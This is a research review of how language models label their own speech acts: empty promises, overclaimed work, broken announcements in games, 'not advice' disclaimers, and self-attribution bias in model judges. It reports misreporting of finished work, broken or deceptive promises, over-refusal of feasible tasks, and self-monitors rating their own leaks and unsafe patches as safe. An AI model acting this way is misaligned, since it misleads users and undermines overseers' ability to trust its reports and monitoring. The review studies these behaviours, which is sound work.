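| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Over-refusal, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
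| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| State the facts | 25.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Capability card | 5.3% | 10.4% | 15.7% |
| Rewrite flagged replies | 3.4% | 2.3% | 7.7% |

Telling the models what the system could do nearly halved the failures where they had no way to act later, but made no difference where they had a scheduler. The models were not told to use the scheduler. Missing information doesn't fully explain empty promises, because a quarter of replies still failed after the models had read that they couldn't act later, including 56% of replies to users who asked them to remember something. "I'll remember that" may be the usual polite answer, which a model gives without checking it against its instructions.

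The capability card removed most failures when the models had no tools. When they had a scheduler, the card more than doubled over-refusal, with models declining to set reminders they could have set.

Rewriting worked best. It added less than one percentage point of over-refusal in the setup with a scheduler and five points in the setup with memory. But it can't add a missing tool call. If the model could have set a reminder and didn't, rewriting makes the reply honest but still leaves the user without a reminder. The results may also overstate how well rewriting works, because the same checker flagged the original replies and scored the rewritten ones.

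### A checker that knows the deployment

The checker is an external classifier, and it separates reading the promise from knowing whether the system can keep it. It works in five steps:

1. GPT-6.1 Sol reads the user's message, the reply and any tool calls, and copies out each promise of later action. It notes who is supposed to act, what triggers the action and which abilities the action needs. At this stage it doesn't know what the system can do.
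2. Fixed rules compare those needs with a list of the system's tools and runtime properties. They decide whether the system can keep the promise, how it fails if not, and which tool call would anchor it. GPT-6.1 Sol decides the few cases that the rules don't cover, this time with the list in front of it.
3. A program looks for the required call in the log.
4. GPT-6.1 Sol answers five yes-or-no questions about the reply, including whether it claims a completed action that no tool performed and whether it declines the request.
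5. A program combines these answers into one of eight outcomes, such as an empty commitment, an anchored promise or an over-refusal.

Two people labelled 300 replies from the open-weight models by hand, with 100 labelled by both. They agreed almost perfectly on the outcome (κ = 0.94). The checker agreed with them less closely (κ = 0.70). It caught 92% of the replies that people labelled as failures, but only 69% of the replies it flagged had that label. Its typical mistake was to label a reply an empty promise when people had labelled it an honest refusal or a question. Even if every such disagreement counts as a success for the model, the failure rate only drops from 45.9% to 31.5%. Empty promises are therefore common in these models, though the exact rate is uncertain.

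The researchers also compared the checker's first step with the "commissive" label in DailyDialog, the set of everyday dialogues on which GPT-4o had trouble with commissives. Agreement on 300 utterances was only κ = 0.10. DailyDialog's commissives include accepting an offer and agreeing to act within the conversation, while the checker detects only promises to act after the current reply. Both definitions are reasonable, so a score for recognising commissives is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

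The checker was much less accurate on ordinary conversations. It flagged apparent empty commitments in a set of about 49,000 replies from 2023 and 2024 ChatGPT logs, and human reviewers confirmed only 7 of the 49 they reviewed. Most of the others were promises inside a story, email or role-play the user had requested, or descriptions of what the model was about to do in the same reply. A cover letter that includes "I will follow up next week" commits the applicant, not the chatbot. The checker often missed this distinction, which is necessary for labelling a model's speech acts correctly.

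The checker also has an advantage unrelated to reading, because it has a full description of the deployment. Developers usually describe a model's tools to it but rarely tell it whether it will run again. A fair comparison would give the checker and the model the same description.

### What this implies for self-labels

*Empty Commitments* measured the promises that models made but did not ask models to label their own replies. The 45.9% figure is therefore not an error rate for self-labels, since a model can make an empty promise and still label it correctly.

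The results suggest that a label such as "a promise I can keep" would often be wrong, at least from small models that know little about their runtime. But a model might recognise that a promise was empty if asked directly, even though it didn't consider this while writing. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, found a similar difference with tools. They asked 18 models which tools a task needed, and separately let the models attempt the task. They scored both the answers and the tool calls from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct set of tools.

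On tasks that needed outside tools, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98 for naming them and 94 for using them, and the older GPT-4o scored 99 and 84. On tasks that needed no tools, GPT-5.5 scored 68 when asked what the task required but only 33 when doing it, because it often called tools anyway. Asking a model directly can therefore bring out knowledge that it doesn't apply while working. However, these questions were about what a task requires, and a model can know that a reminder needs a scheduler without knowing whether its system has one.

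An evaluator could test this by asking a model three questions after it makes a promise: "Was that a promise?", "Can this system keep it?" and "Have you set anything up?" The evaluator would check the first answer against readers' judgments, the second against the system's configuration, and the third against its log. A single score for all three would not show which kind of knowledge the model lacked.

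### Claims of finished work

GPT-6.1 Sol's record of no false action claims comes from replies to single requests, such as setting one reminder. In long tasks, other frontier models often make false claims. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five file-review tasks, such as checking a billing service for security problems, and compared each final report with the log of what the model had opened. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 but not GPT-6.1 Sol.

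In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the model left at least one file entirely unread. The test was lenient, since a file counted as read if the model had read a single line that appeared in no other file. The model falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of the incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%. Models that made this false claim missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for models that had opened every file.

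These rates are for demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections of files partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Still, the model's context included the log of what it had opened, so it could have checked its claim before making it. A model's statement about its own output can evidently be wrong even when the evidence is in its context, and an evaluator shouldn't assume that a model checks its log before answering "Have you set anything up?"

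### Who can cancel a promise

An unfulfilled promise isn't always broken, because the person the model made it to may have released the model from it. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied this in simulated workplace chats in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*. In one chat, Alice asks an assistant to book a room once a meeting's agenda is final, and the assistant agrees. Someone then cancels the request. Only Alice, a person she has named to decide, or someone the operator's policy authorises can release the assistant from its promise. A manager can't do so on the basis of seniority alone.

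The researchers wrote the assistant's promise themselves so that all six models started from the same words. They then looked for two errors: carrying out a promise after a valid release, and dropping one because someone with no right to cancel it said to. Smaller models tended to make the first error. Without a policy in the prompt, Qwen3.5-9B carried out the promise in 69% of cases where the person it was made to had directly cancelled it. It typically replied "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday" and then booked the room a few turns later.

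Larger models more often obeyed the wrong person. When a colleague directly cancelled the promise, Qwen3.8-27B dropped it in 89% of cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%. The figure for GPT-6.1 Sol overstates its obedience, since it also left undone 17% of the promises that nobody had cancelled. All of those came from one type of task, in which the model was supposed to post an announcement but the researchers had forgotten to supply the text.

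Adding a policy that stated who may cancel a promise raised GPT-6.1 Sol's overall accuracy from 50% to 81%, but barely helped the smaller models with released promises. A ledger in which the model recorded each promise and any change to it did help them. Qwen3.5-9B still carried out 67% of validly released promises without the ledger, but 6% with it. However, when models had the ledger without the policy, they recorded many cancellations from people who had no right to make them. GPT-6 Luna, another OpenAI model, did best with both, reaching 83% accuracy, up from 49% with the policy alone.

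These results matter when a model labels its reply some time after giving it. "I promised Alice the room" stays true of the original message whatever happens later, but "I still owe Alice the room" becomes false once she cancels. Qwen3.5-9B's acknowledgements show that what the model says when Alice cancels doesn't reliably predict what it will do. An evaluator who asks "Did you promise to book it?" should therefore make clear whether the question is about the original speech act or the current obligation.

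### Promises that a model could have kept

A model can fail to keep a promise because it forgets, even when the task is feasible and the user hasn't released it from the promise. In *PM-Bench*, Liu and Gabriel (2026) tested whether models working on other tasks in a simulated week would remember to act on earlier requests at the right moment. The best system, which used GPT-5.4, reached an F1 of only 65.1%. Counting undone tasks as broken promises would mistake some of this forgetting for a deliberate choice.

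Models can also break an agreement almost immediately after making it. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told models to open files one at a time. In all ten trials, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed and then used a shortcut. When Shin removed the tools that made the shortcut possible, the models followed the procedure in 75% of sessions, so they had been able to comply. These were older models, and the behaviour alone doesn't show whether they chose to break the agreement or never connected it with what they did next.

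Nine people who saw only the text of the sessions identified none of the 15 in which the model had complied. Shin argues that no reader, human or machine, could reliably detect the gap from text alone. That is too strong as a general claim, because a report can contain details that reveal the shortcut. But having the log clearly makes it easier to tell whether the model kept such a promise.

Economic games give models a clearer reason to break promises. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on six such games. In one, five diners agree to split the bill equally. The cheap dish costs $2 and gives $5 of enjoyment, while the expensive one costs $8 and gives $10. A diner who switches to the expensive dish gains $5 of enjoyment but pays only $1.20 of the extra $6. If everyone switches, though, each diner's net benefit falls from $3 to $2.

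In each prompt, the researchers told the model what it had publicly announced and asked for its actual choice. Across the games, models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. These probably don't all count as broken promises. The researchers had assigned the announcements, attached no penalty to ignoring them, and told the models to maximise their payout. A reader might reasonably take "I'll order the cheap dish" as a statement of intention or a bargaining move. For most models, the reasoning behind a typical deviation showed little or no awareness of going back on anything. But the researchers asked for only brief reasoning, so a model could have been aware of it without mentioning it.

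In a follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 write their own announcements. Before each round, each model privately stated what it would announce and what it would do. How often the models broke their announcements depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in one game and 61.9% in another, while GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 15.3% to 96.7%. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, the model had already written the deviation into its private plan more than 90% of the time.

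Agents that didn't do what they announced weren't always being selfish. In the dining game, Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. This left their group better off than the group of GPT-5.2 agents, who ordered the expensive dish. In groups that mixed models, some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as cheap talk, which commits nobody to anything. Models that disagree about this might also label the same announcement differently, but the researchers didn't ask them for labels.

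The private plans come close to self-reports about sincerity, because a model sometimes states in them that it won't do what it is about to announce. Anyone who reads the plan learns the same thing, so it isn't evidence of privileged access, although the other players saw only the announcement. An insincere promise is still a promise, so an evaluator has to ask separately whether the model intends to keep it, and can check the answer against the plan if the model wrote one.

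## Information or advice: disclaimers as self-labels

Chatbots already label some of their replies without being asked. The most familiar label is "This is general information, not advice," which classifies the reply's speech act as informing rather than recommending. By the competent reader's standard, the label is correct only if such a reader would take the rest of the reply as information.

Two other disclaimers often appear in place of a self-label that calls the text information rather than advice. "I'm not a doctor" describes the speaker, and someone who isn't a doctor can still recommend a drug. "Please see a doctor" is a recommendation. Researchers have mostly counted these two disclaimers, so their figures are only indirect evidence about the self-label.

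### A regulator's test

European financial regulators have had to distinguish information from advice, because firms generally need authorisation to give investment advice and must make sure it suits the client. The relevant EU law, MiFID II, defines investment advice as personal recommendations about transactions in financial instruments, such as shares and funds. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) explained how to apply this definition in its *Supervisory briefing on understanding the definition of advice under MiFID II* (2023). The non-binding briefing covers automated advisers as well as human ones. A communication counts as investment advice only if the answer to all five of the briefing's questions is yes.

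Regulators start by asking whether the firm has recommended anything. Information consists of facts and figures, without comment on what they mean for the investor's decision. A recommendation includes a suggestion, which can be implicit. Calling a fund "best in class" and listing its awards may count as a recommendation, and so may telling a client that investors like her are buying it. This can be true even if the firm didn't mean to recommend anything and the client doesn't act on the suggestion.

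The next test is whether the recommendation concerns a transaction in a specific financial instrument. Advice to buy, not buy, sell or hold a particular share qualifies. Advice to prefer bonds to shares, or Japan to Europe, is "generic advice", which usually falls outside the definition. A firm can't avoid the definition by naming three funds and calling them equally suitable.

The third question is whether the firm either presents the recommendation as suitable for the client or bases it on her circumstances, such as her income, goals and appetite for risk. The answer depends on how the recommendation would look to a reasonable observer, so a firm that has collected a client's details can't avoid a yes by ignoring them. A recommendation can still count as advice if it doesn't suit the client. This matters for chatbots because, according to *One Size Fits None* (2026), the investments that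 models suggest mostly follow the client's stated tolerance for risk and take too little account of age, income and how soon the client needs the money.

The last two questions are about the audience. A newspaper column or a public list of "funds of the month" addresses the public, while a private message or an interactive program can address one person. That person must also be acting as an investor, as ordinary savers almost always are.

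Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she will retire in four years and hates losing money, and asks what to do with her €40,000 in savings. A generic reply might be: "Bond prices usually move less than share prices. Funds charge yearly fees, which reduce your returns. This is general information, not advice." A tailored one might be: "Since you retire in four years and hate losses, the Alder Short Bond Fund would suit you best. I'd move the €40,000 there. This is general information, not advice."

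| Question | Generic reply | Tailored reply |
|---|---|---|
| Does it recommend anything? | No, it states facts | Yes |
| Does it concern a specific transaction? | No | Yes, buying units in the Alder fund |
| Does it present the transaction as suitable, or draw on her circumstances? | No | Yes, both |
| Does it address her in particular? | Yes, in a private chat | Yes, in a private chat |
| Does it address her as an investor? | Yes | Yes |
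| Is "not advice" correct? | Yes | No |

The two replies contain the same disclaimer, which is correct in one and wrong in the other. (MiFID II has exemptions, so the tailored reply would not necessarily break the law.)

A third reply shows where the legal test and ordinary usage differ. If the chatbot writes "With four years to go, I'd hold mostly bonds", most readers would call that a recommendation, and it draws on the user's circumstances. But it names no specific investment, so it is only generic advice under MiFID II. The disclaimer "This is not advice" would be true in the regulator's sense but false in the everyday sense, which is probably the one the user has in mind.

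An evaluator also has to read the whole conversation. In one of ESMA's examples, a firm's alert to a client that a share has reached a certain price is information on its own, but part of a recommendation if the firm had earlier recommended buying at that price. *Between the Lines* (2026), on detecting investment advice in chatbot conversations, likewise treats the classification as dependent on the dialogue so far and the user's intent. A disclaimer could therefore be correct for the latest message in isolation but wrong in context.

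### Medicine, law and the developers' rules

In medicine and law, people also use "advice" for statements that don't recommend anything. "Your results point to an iron deficiency" and "Your landlord has to return the deposit" are both assertions, but they apply expert knowledge to one person's situation, which is work that usually requires a licence. A model could correctly label either statement as informing and still have given what a doctor or lawyer would call advice.

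Two Californian laws on medical chatbots concern who is speaking, or who seems to be, and apply whether the message informs or recommends. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Directional AI Advice* that Assembly Bill 489, signed in October 2025, forbids wording or design that implies that an AI system's care comes from a licensed health professional. Assembly Bill 3030, which the law firm Baker Donelson describes in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, requires a disclaimer on AI-generated clinical messages to patients unless a licensed professional has checked them.

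Developers' own rules distinguish information from advice mainly by whether a reply applies to an individual. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, sets special requirements for what it calls high-risk AI recommendations. In finance, these are personalised recommendations to buy, sell, hold or choose among specific investments, which is close to the European definition. In medicine, they include diagnoses and interpretations of someone's test results, and in law, advice to people about their rights. A qualified person must review such a recommendation before it reaches anyone who might rely on it, and the recipient must be told that AI produced it. Anthropic exempts general information, such as how a treatment works or the contents of a law, if it isn't applied to the individual's circumstances. The exemption depends on the reply's content, so adding "not advice"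 to a tailored recommendation wouldn't exempt it.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bar customers from offering others AI tools that give "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Customers also may not imply that the AI has professional credentials. The company's October 2025 wording barred the "provision" of such advice, which led some users to expect that ChatGPT would stop answering medical and legal questions. ChatGPT continued to answer them, as Tom's Guide reported in *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice*.

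These policies govern what customers do with the models. OpenAI sets out how the models should behave in a separate document, the Model Spec. The February 2025 version contained a rule called "Provide information without giving regulated advice", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. According to Chen and colleagues, the April 2025 version told models to give medical information but not definitive advice, and to include disclaimers that direct users to licensed professionals. On mental health, models were not to diagnose conditions or recommend specific treatments. The rule told models both which speech act to perform and to attach a disclaimer, so a model could include the disclaimer and still break the rule by giving definitive advice.

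### How often models use disclaimers

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) made the best-known measurement, in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*. They asked 17 language models each of 500 medical questions that people commonly search for online, three times per question. They counted statements such as "I am an AI" or "I am not qualified to give medical advice" as disclaimers, but not suggestions to see a doctor. The share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models released in 2022 to 12.4% for those from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

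These models did disclaim less over time, but the averages make the decline look smoother than it was. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most of the 2024 average comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which disclaimed in 57.2% of replies while most of that year's other models almost never did. The researchers also tested models on medical images and report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure looks like an error, since their separate results for that year's four models average about 10%. The average is that high because Gemini 2.0 Flash still disclaimed on 69% of chest X-rays and about a quarter of the other images.

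Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, tested newer models on mental health. They wrote 19 cases, such as a person with four months of depression, each in three versions: a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a relative, and a person describing themselves. They followed each case with one of five questions, such as whether the model would recommend any medication. A judge model labelled the 35,055 replies from the 41 models.

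Of all the replies, 11% included a disclaimer that the model was an AI, not a doctor or not qualified to give medical advice, and 85% recommended consulting a professional. Twenty-one models included the disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their replies, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included it in 91%. The table shows a few of the more recent models.

| Model | Replies to clinicians with a disclaimer | Replies to patients with a disclaimer |
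|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 28% |
| Grok 4.6 | 7% | 40% |

The 11% figure is fairly reliable, since two human coders agreed on whether such a disclaimer was present for 93% of replies in a test sample. The 85% figure is less reliable, because the coders agreed on whether the model had recommended a professional for only 77% of replies. They also found such a recommendation in 74% of the sample, while the judge found one in 85%.

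Sharma's and Flathers's studies used different questions, so the 11% rate in 2026 doesn't mean that disclaimers have come back since Sharma's study. Both studies tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which disclaimed in 80.7% of its replies to Sharma's mental health questions but in no more than 24% of its replies to any version of Flathers's cases. The model version may have changed between the studies, but such a large gap suggests that the rate depends heavily on how people phrase the question.

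### Whether disclaimers track what the reply does

If models used disclaimers as accurate self-labels, disclaimers would be common on replies that only inform and rare on replies that recommend. Neither study compared the two kinds of reply directly, but their results suggest that disclaimers depend mostly on other things.

Disclaimer rates vary with the topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo disclaimed often on Sharma's mental health questions but in only 0.3% of replies about the safety of medicines, although "Can I take these two together?" invites a recommendation at least as much as a question about anxiety does. Across all the models, rates ranged from 14.1% for symptoms and treatment to 2.5% for the safety of medicines. Sharma and colleagues also found that models disclaimed more often when an image showed something serious, such as a malignant growth, so these disclaimers depended on how dangerous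 the condition was rather than on whether the model was informing or recommending.

Disclaimers also depend on who is asking. In the mental health study, they appeared in 14% of replies to patients and caregivers and 6% of replies to clinicians about the same cases. This pattern fits a disclaimer meant to protect laypeople better than one meant to describe the reply. Models gave clinicians more specific recommendations, often with doses, but they recommended treatments to everyone. Based on Flathers and colleagues' totals, an average reply named about 14 treatments or other forms of help and recommended about 12 of them, so very few of the replies with disclaimers can have contained only information.

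Most of those disclaimers were probably true, since the models are not doctors. But a user could wrongly infer from "I'm not qualified to give medical advice" that the model hasn't given any.

In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) looked for replies about food and eating disorders that open with a warning or a suggestion to see a specialist, then give dietary advice anyway. They call this disclaimer-compliance. They sent 11,712 prompts to three small open models from 2024 and sorted the replies with keyword rules. Disclaimer-compliance was rare, at 0% for Qwen 2.5, under 0.1% for Llama 3.1 and up to 7% for Gemma 2, depending on the kind of prompt. Advice with no warning was much more common, so missing labels were a bigger problem than false ones in these models. When the context suggested an eating disorder and the request was otherwise ordinary, Qwen gave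 unqualified advice 54% of the time. Results may differ for larger models or other subjects.

Evaluators can make the mismatch worse. *WildSEEK* (2026) scores models partly on whether they use disclaimers properly. A reply loses the point if it gives personalised high-stakes guidance without a disclaimer or a referral to a professional, while general explanations need neither. This is sensible for referrals such as "please see a doctor". But a personalised reply can also keep the point by saying "this is general information, not advice", which is false of that reply and would be true of the general explanations that need no disclaimer. An evaluator could avoid this by giving credit only for disclaimers that are true of the reply, such as "This is a recommendation based on what you've told me, and a doctor should check it."

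### Whether a disclaimer can undo a recommendation

The best argument for disclaimers is Austin's point that speakers can help settle which speech act an ambiguous utterance performs by saying how to take it. Suppose a user asks about the Alder fund and the model lists its fees and past returns. She may wonder whether the model is endorsing the fund, and "I'm not suggesting you buy it" answers that. ESMA similarly accepts that a firm that has previously made recommendations to a client can use a disclaimer to make clear that it is only providing information this time.

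But ESMA also holds that if a firm tells a client that a product would suit her needs, even a clear and prominent disclaimer is unlikely to stop that from being advice. Saying that the firm won't use the client's details to make a recommendation doesn't help either, if she could reasonably expect that it had used them. Statements that limit the firm's responsibility have no effect on whether the communication counts as advice.

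This seems right for chatbots too. "The Alder fund would suit you best" isn't ambiguous, so the disclaimer has nothing to clarify and can only contradict it. A reader who has to choose between them has good reason to go by the recommendation, because it mentions a fund, a sum and her reasons for investing, while the disclaimer is a stock phrase she may have seen under dozens of unrelated replies.

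"Not advice" under a recommendation might mean "I'm not a licensed adviser" or "Don't hold us responsible," rather than deny that the text recommends anything. Lawyers often read such wording in developers' terms the second way, as Bloomberg Government reports in *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*. If so, the phrase doesn't contradict the recommendation, but it also doesn't label the speech act, so it can't count as evidence that a model can tell whether it has informed or recommended. It may also fail to limit liability, since the tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* held the airline responsible for its chatbot's words even though the chatbot had linked to the correct policy.

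The most relevant experiment gives only a partial answer to whether disclaimers change how users take a reply. Chen and colleagues ran a month-long trial at a large public hospital in China, covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits, in which a random group of patients was offered a chatbot to talk to before seeing the doctor. The chatbot added cautions, such as warnings about side effects, to 70% of its general mentions of medicines and 88% of its mentions of antibiotics. When it recommended diagnostic tests, it gave no caution 94.5% of the time.

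Treatment shifted in the same direction. Among patients offered the chatbot, the share who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share of visits that included a test rose by 2.7 points from 23%. Only 17% of these patients used the chatbot, so the effect on those who did was probably much larger, which the researchers estimate as a 27-point drop in prescriptions and a 16-point rise in tests. The effects were concentrated among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' input, which suggests that patients brought what they had read to the consultation.

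These patients clearly didn't treat the replies as background reading. The result also makes "I was only informing you" a doubtful label for the cautions. A list of an antibiotic's side effects states facts, but a patient deciding whether to take the drug may reasonably read the list as a suggestion not to, which is still a recommendation.

The trial doesn't show what a disclaimer adds, because every patient with access used the same chatbot. According to Chen and colleagues, Luettgau and colleagues reported in 2025 that a large majority of users follow personal advice from chatbots even when the stakes are high, which suggests that the usual disclaimers have limited effect, if any. To measure that effect, researchers could give two groups the same replies, adding "This is general information, not advice" for only one, then ask both groups whether the chatbot had recommended anything and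 record what each person did. If the disclaimer works as its defenders hope, it should change users' answers about ambiguous replies. For the tailored reply about the Alder fund, a change would mean that the disclaimer had led users to misread a recommendation.

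## Whether a model judges its own output as it judges another's

A chatbot that has just written "The Alder fund would suit you best" might label the sentence as information, even if the same model would label it a recommendation had another chatbot written it. Researchers can test for this double standard by keeping the text the same and changing only who appears to have written it. They have done this with ratings of quality and risk but apparently not with speech act labels, so their results support a prediction about how models label their own speech acts but don't test it.

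### One patch, three formats

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant experiment, in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They had models produce something, such as a patch (a proposed change to a program), and rate it in three formats. In the same-turn format, the model writes the patch and rates it in one response. In the previous-turn format, the patch appears as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating. In the fresh-context format, a user pastes the patch into a new conversation. A model shows self-attribution bias if it rates the same output more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

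The researchers also varied whether a model judged output it had just produced (on-policy) or output from elsewhere (off-policy). They could still insert off-policy output into the conversation as if the model had written it. The models date from 2024 to August 2025 and include GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so they are well behind today's.

In one task, models wrote patches for real bugs in software projects and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The projects' own tests showed which patches worked. The researchers scored these ratings by AUROC, which here is the chance that a passing patch gets a higher rating than a failing one. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same turn. GPT-5 raised its ratings of failing patches more than its ratings of passing ones.

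A second task used the same projects, but the researchers added requests for unsafe code in comments disguised as maintainers' notes. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied, so approving any of them was a mistake. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own.

Khullar and colleagues also tested models that use a computer through tools. In one scenario, an AI assistant under threat of replacement could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of such a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the conversation presented the leak as the model's own action. Reversals this large were uncommon, but five to ten times as frequent as reversals in the opposite direction. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, which appears to be an earlier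 version of the same work, gives a more typical figure. After researchers forced models to click a phishing link, the models rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

The off-policy results count against the explanation that a follow-up question makes any reviewer more lenient, whoever wrote the patch. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC stayed at 0.99 even in the formats that presented the patches as its own. Across many pairs of models, ratings rose most when the model had actually written the patch.

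This pattern did not hold everywhere, as ratings also shifted in 200 computer-use scenarios whose actions came from other sources. Seven of the ten models listed rated essays they had not written more harshly when the conversation credited them with the writing, and Gemma 3 27B was harsher by 2.4 points out of 10. An evaluator who tests a chatbot's self-labels on stored replies from other sources could therefore miss a bias that affects its live replies, or find the opposite bias.

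The researchers varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the risk of its code and found no consistent effect on the bias. The bias sometimes weakened when the reasoning was long, perhaps because the situation then looked less like judging something the model had just written.

### Telling a model whose work it is

An unsafe patch's place in the conversation affected a model's ratings much more than any statement about who wrote it. In fresh contexts, Khullar and colleagues told each model that it had written the patch, that another model had written it, or nothing about its author. A model's average ratings typically differed by less than half a point out of 10 across these three conditions, so telling a model that it had written the patch did not by itself cause the bias.

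The later study *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that stated authorship does matter somewhat. The researchers had ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, choose ingredients for a story from the same list of 200 sentences. Because no model wrote anything, none could recognise its own style. The models then rated the selections for qualities such as originality and coherence. The researchers described each selection as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", whether or not this was true. Selections described as the model's own scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale, and all ten models favoured them. Actual authorship had no detectable effect on the ratings.

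The two findings conflict less than they seem. A difference of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale, and half a point is 5% of a scale from 0 to 10. Both studies are compatible with a small effect of stated authorship. The task may also matter, since judging a story's originality depends more on taste than identifying a security hole does. Telling a recommendation from an instruction probably falls between the two.

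Some recent models' ratings seem to change little when the models are told who wrote a text. *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of part of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that ratings by that model and Claude Opus 4.6 shifted by less than 0.2 points out of 10 when they were told that Claude had written a transcript. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a measurable bias. But this test concerned stated authorship, and a model could pass it and still judge output from its own earlier turn more leniently.

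Telling a model that it wrote a text can make its judgments more or less favorable. When Chae and colleagues repeated their experiment with research proposals, describing a proposal as the model's own raised scores for novelty and excitement but slightly lowered scores for feasibility. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models faced arguments against answers they had given. They changed their answers more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average, when told that they had produced the argument themselves in an earlier session.

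A model's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier words might explain some of these results better than leniency does. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B about the latitudes of cities and then let it reconsider. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. A chatbot that opened a reply with "Here's some general information" might also stick to that label when the user asks about it later. Asking the same question repeatedly in one conversation is also a poor check, because the model can see its earlier answers.

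### Preferring one's own text

Self-preference is a different bias, in which a model favours its own text when comparing several texts. It is also harder to establish, because a model that writes better answers than other models should prefer its own.

To separate the two, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, compared how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each answered 620 questions from practising US physicians. All eight then ranked the anonymous answers to each question. For a given answer, the measure is:

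bias = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the model that wrote it)

First place is rank 1, so a positive bias means that a model ranked its own answer higher than the other models did. If the others rank an answer fifth on average and its own model ranks it third, the bias is 2. The average bias was 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers, including those whose answers ranked among the weakest. Naming the model that wrote each answer reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places.

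The result may come more from the model using the same standards to write and to judge than from favouritism. If a model's standard for a good medical answer is that it lists every possible cause, the model will write such answers and rank them highly, whoever wrote them. Comparing the ranks given to one answer can't distinguish this effect from a preference for answers because the model wrote them.

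Another explanation for apparent self-preference is uncertainty. A model that gets a hard question wrong may also be unable to tell which of two answers is better, and so sometimes pick its own wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, checked this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model. If the judge picks the replacement just as often, authorship isn't the cause. When they repeated four earlier studies with this control, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Some bias remained. On one set of questions, Gemma 2 9B favoured its own inferior answers 23 percentage points more often than comparable ones from other models.

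Much of the apparent favouritism in a fresh context may therefore have other causes. Chae and colleagues also found no general self-preference in unlabelled selections once they accounted for the quality of each selection and the severity of each judge. A commenter on *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves*, a LessWrong post about the Khullar study, asked whether models also go easier on their own patches in a fresh context. The researchers' comparison showed little sign that they do.

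A model labeling its own output chooses between labels for one text, so self-preference is only indirectly relevant. Self-attribution bias matters more directly when a user asks a chatbot in the same conversation, "What were you doing when you said that?"

### From ratings to labels

Ratings of correctness or risk run from better to worse, but speech act labels usually don't. If the user asked for a recommendation, "I was recommending" is no more flattering than "I was informing you." But the labels carry different amounts of responsibility. Someone who only gives information is responsible for its truth, while someone who gives an instruction is also responsible for what the hearer does because of it. If models judge their own output leniently, they might describe their instructions as recommendations and their recommendations as information. This prediction is testable, but the ratings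 experiments don't establish it.

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), pairs of players made joint decisions and then said how much of each result was their own doing. People who had taken the safer position claimed 47% of the credit for good results but only 30% of the blame for bad ones. AI agents in that position claimed 43% of both. The agents showed little of the human tendency to avoid blame, but they often settled on an even split, so they may not have weighed responsibility at all.

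The direction of the bias might also depend on the chatbot's role. An assistant whose operator has banned financial advice has a reason to call a recommendation "information", while a coaching assistant whose operator wants firm guidance might have a reason to call a mild suggestion an instruction. If the results for failing patches carry over, the bias should be strongest where an accurate label would reveal that the reply broke a rule.

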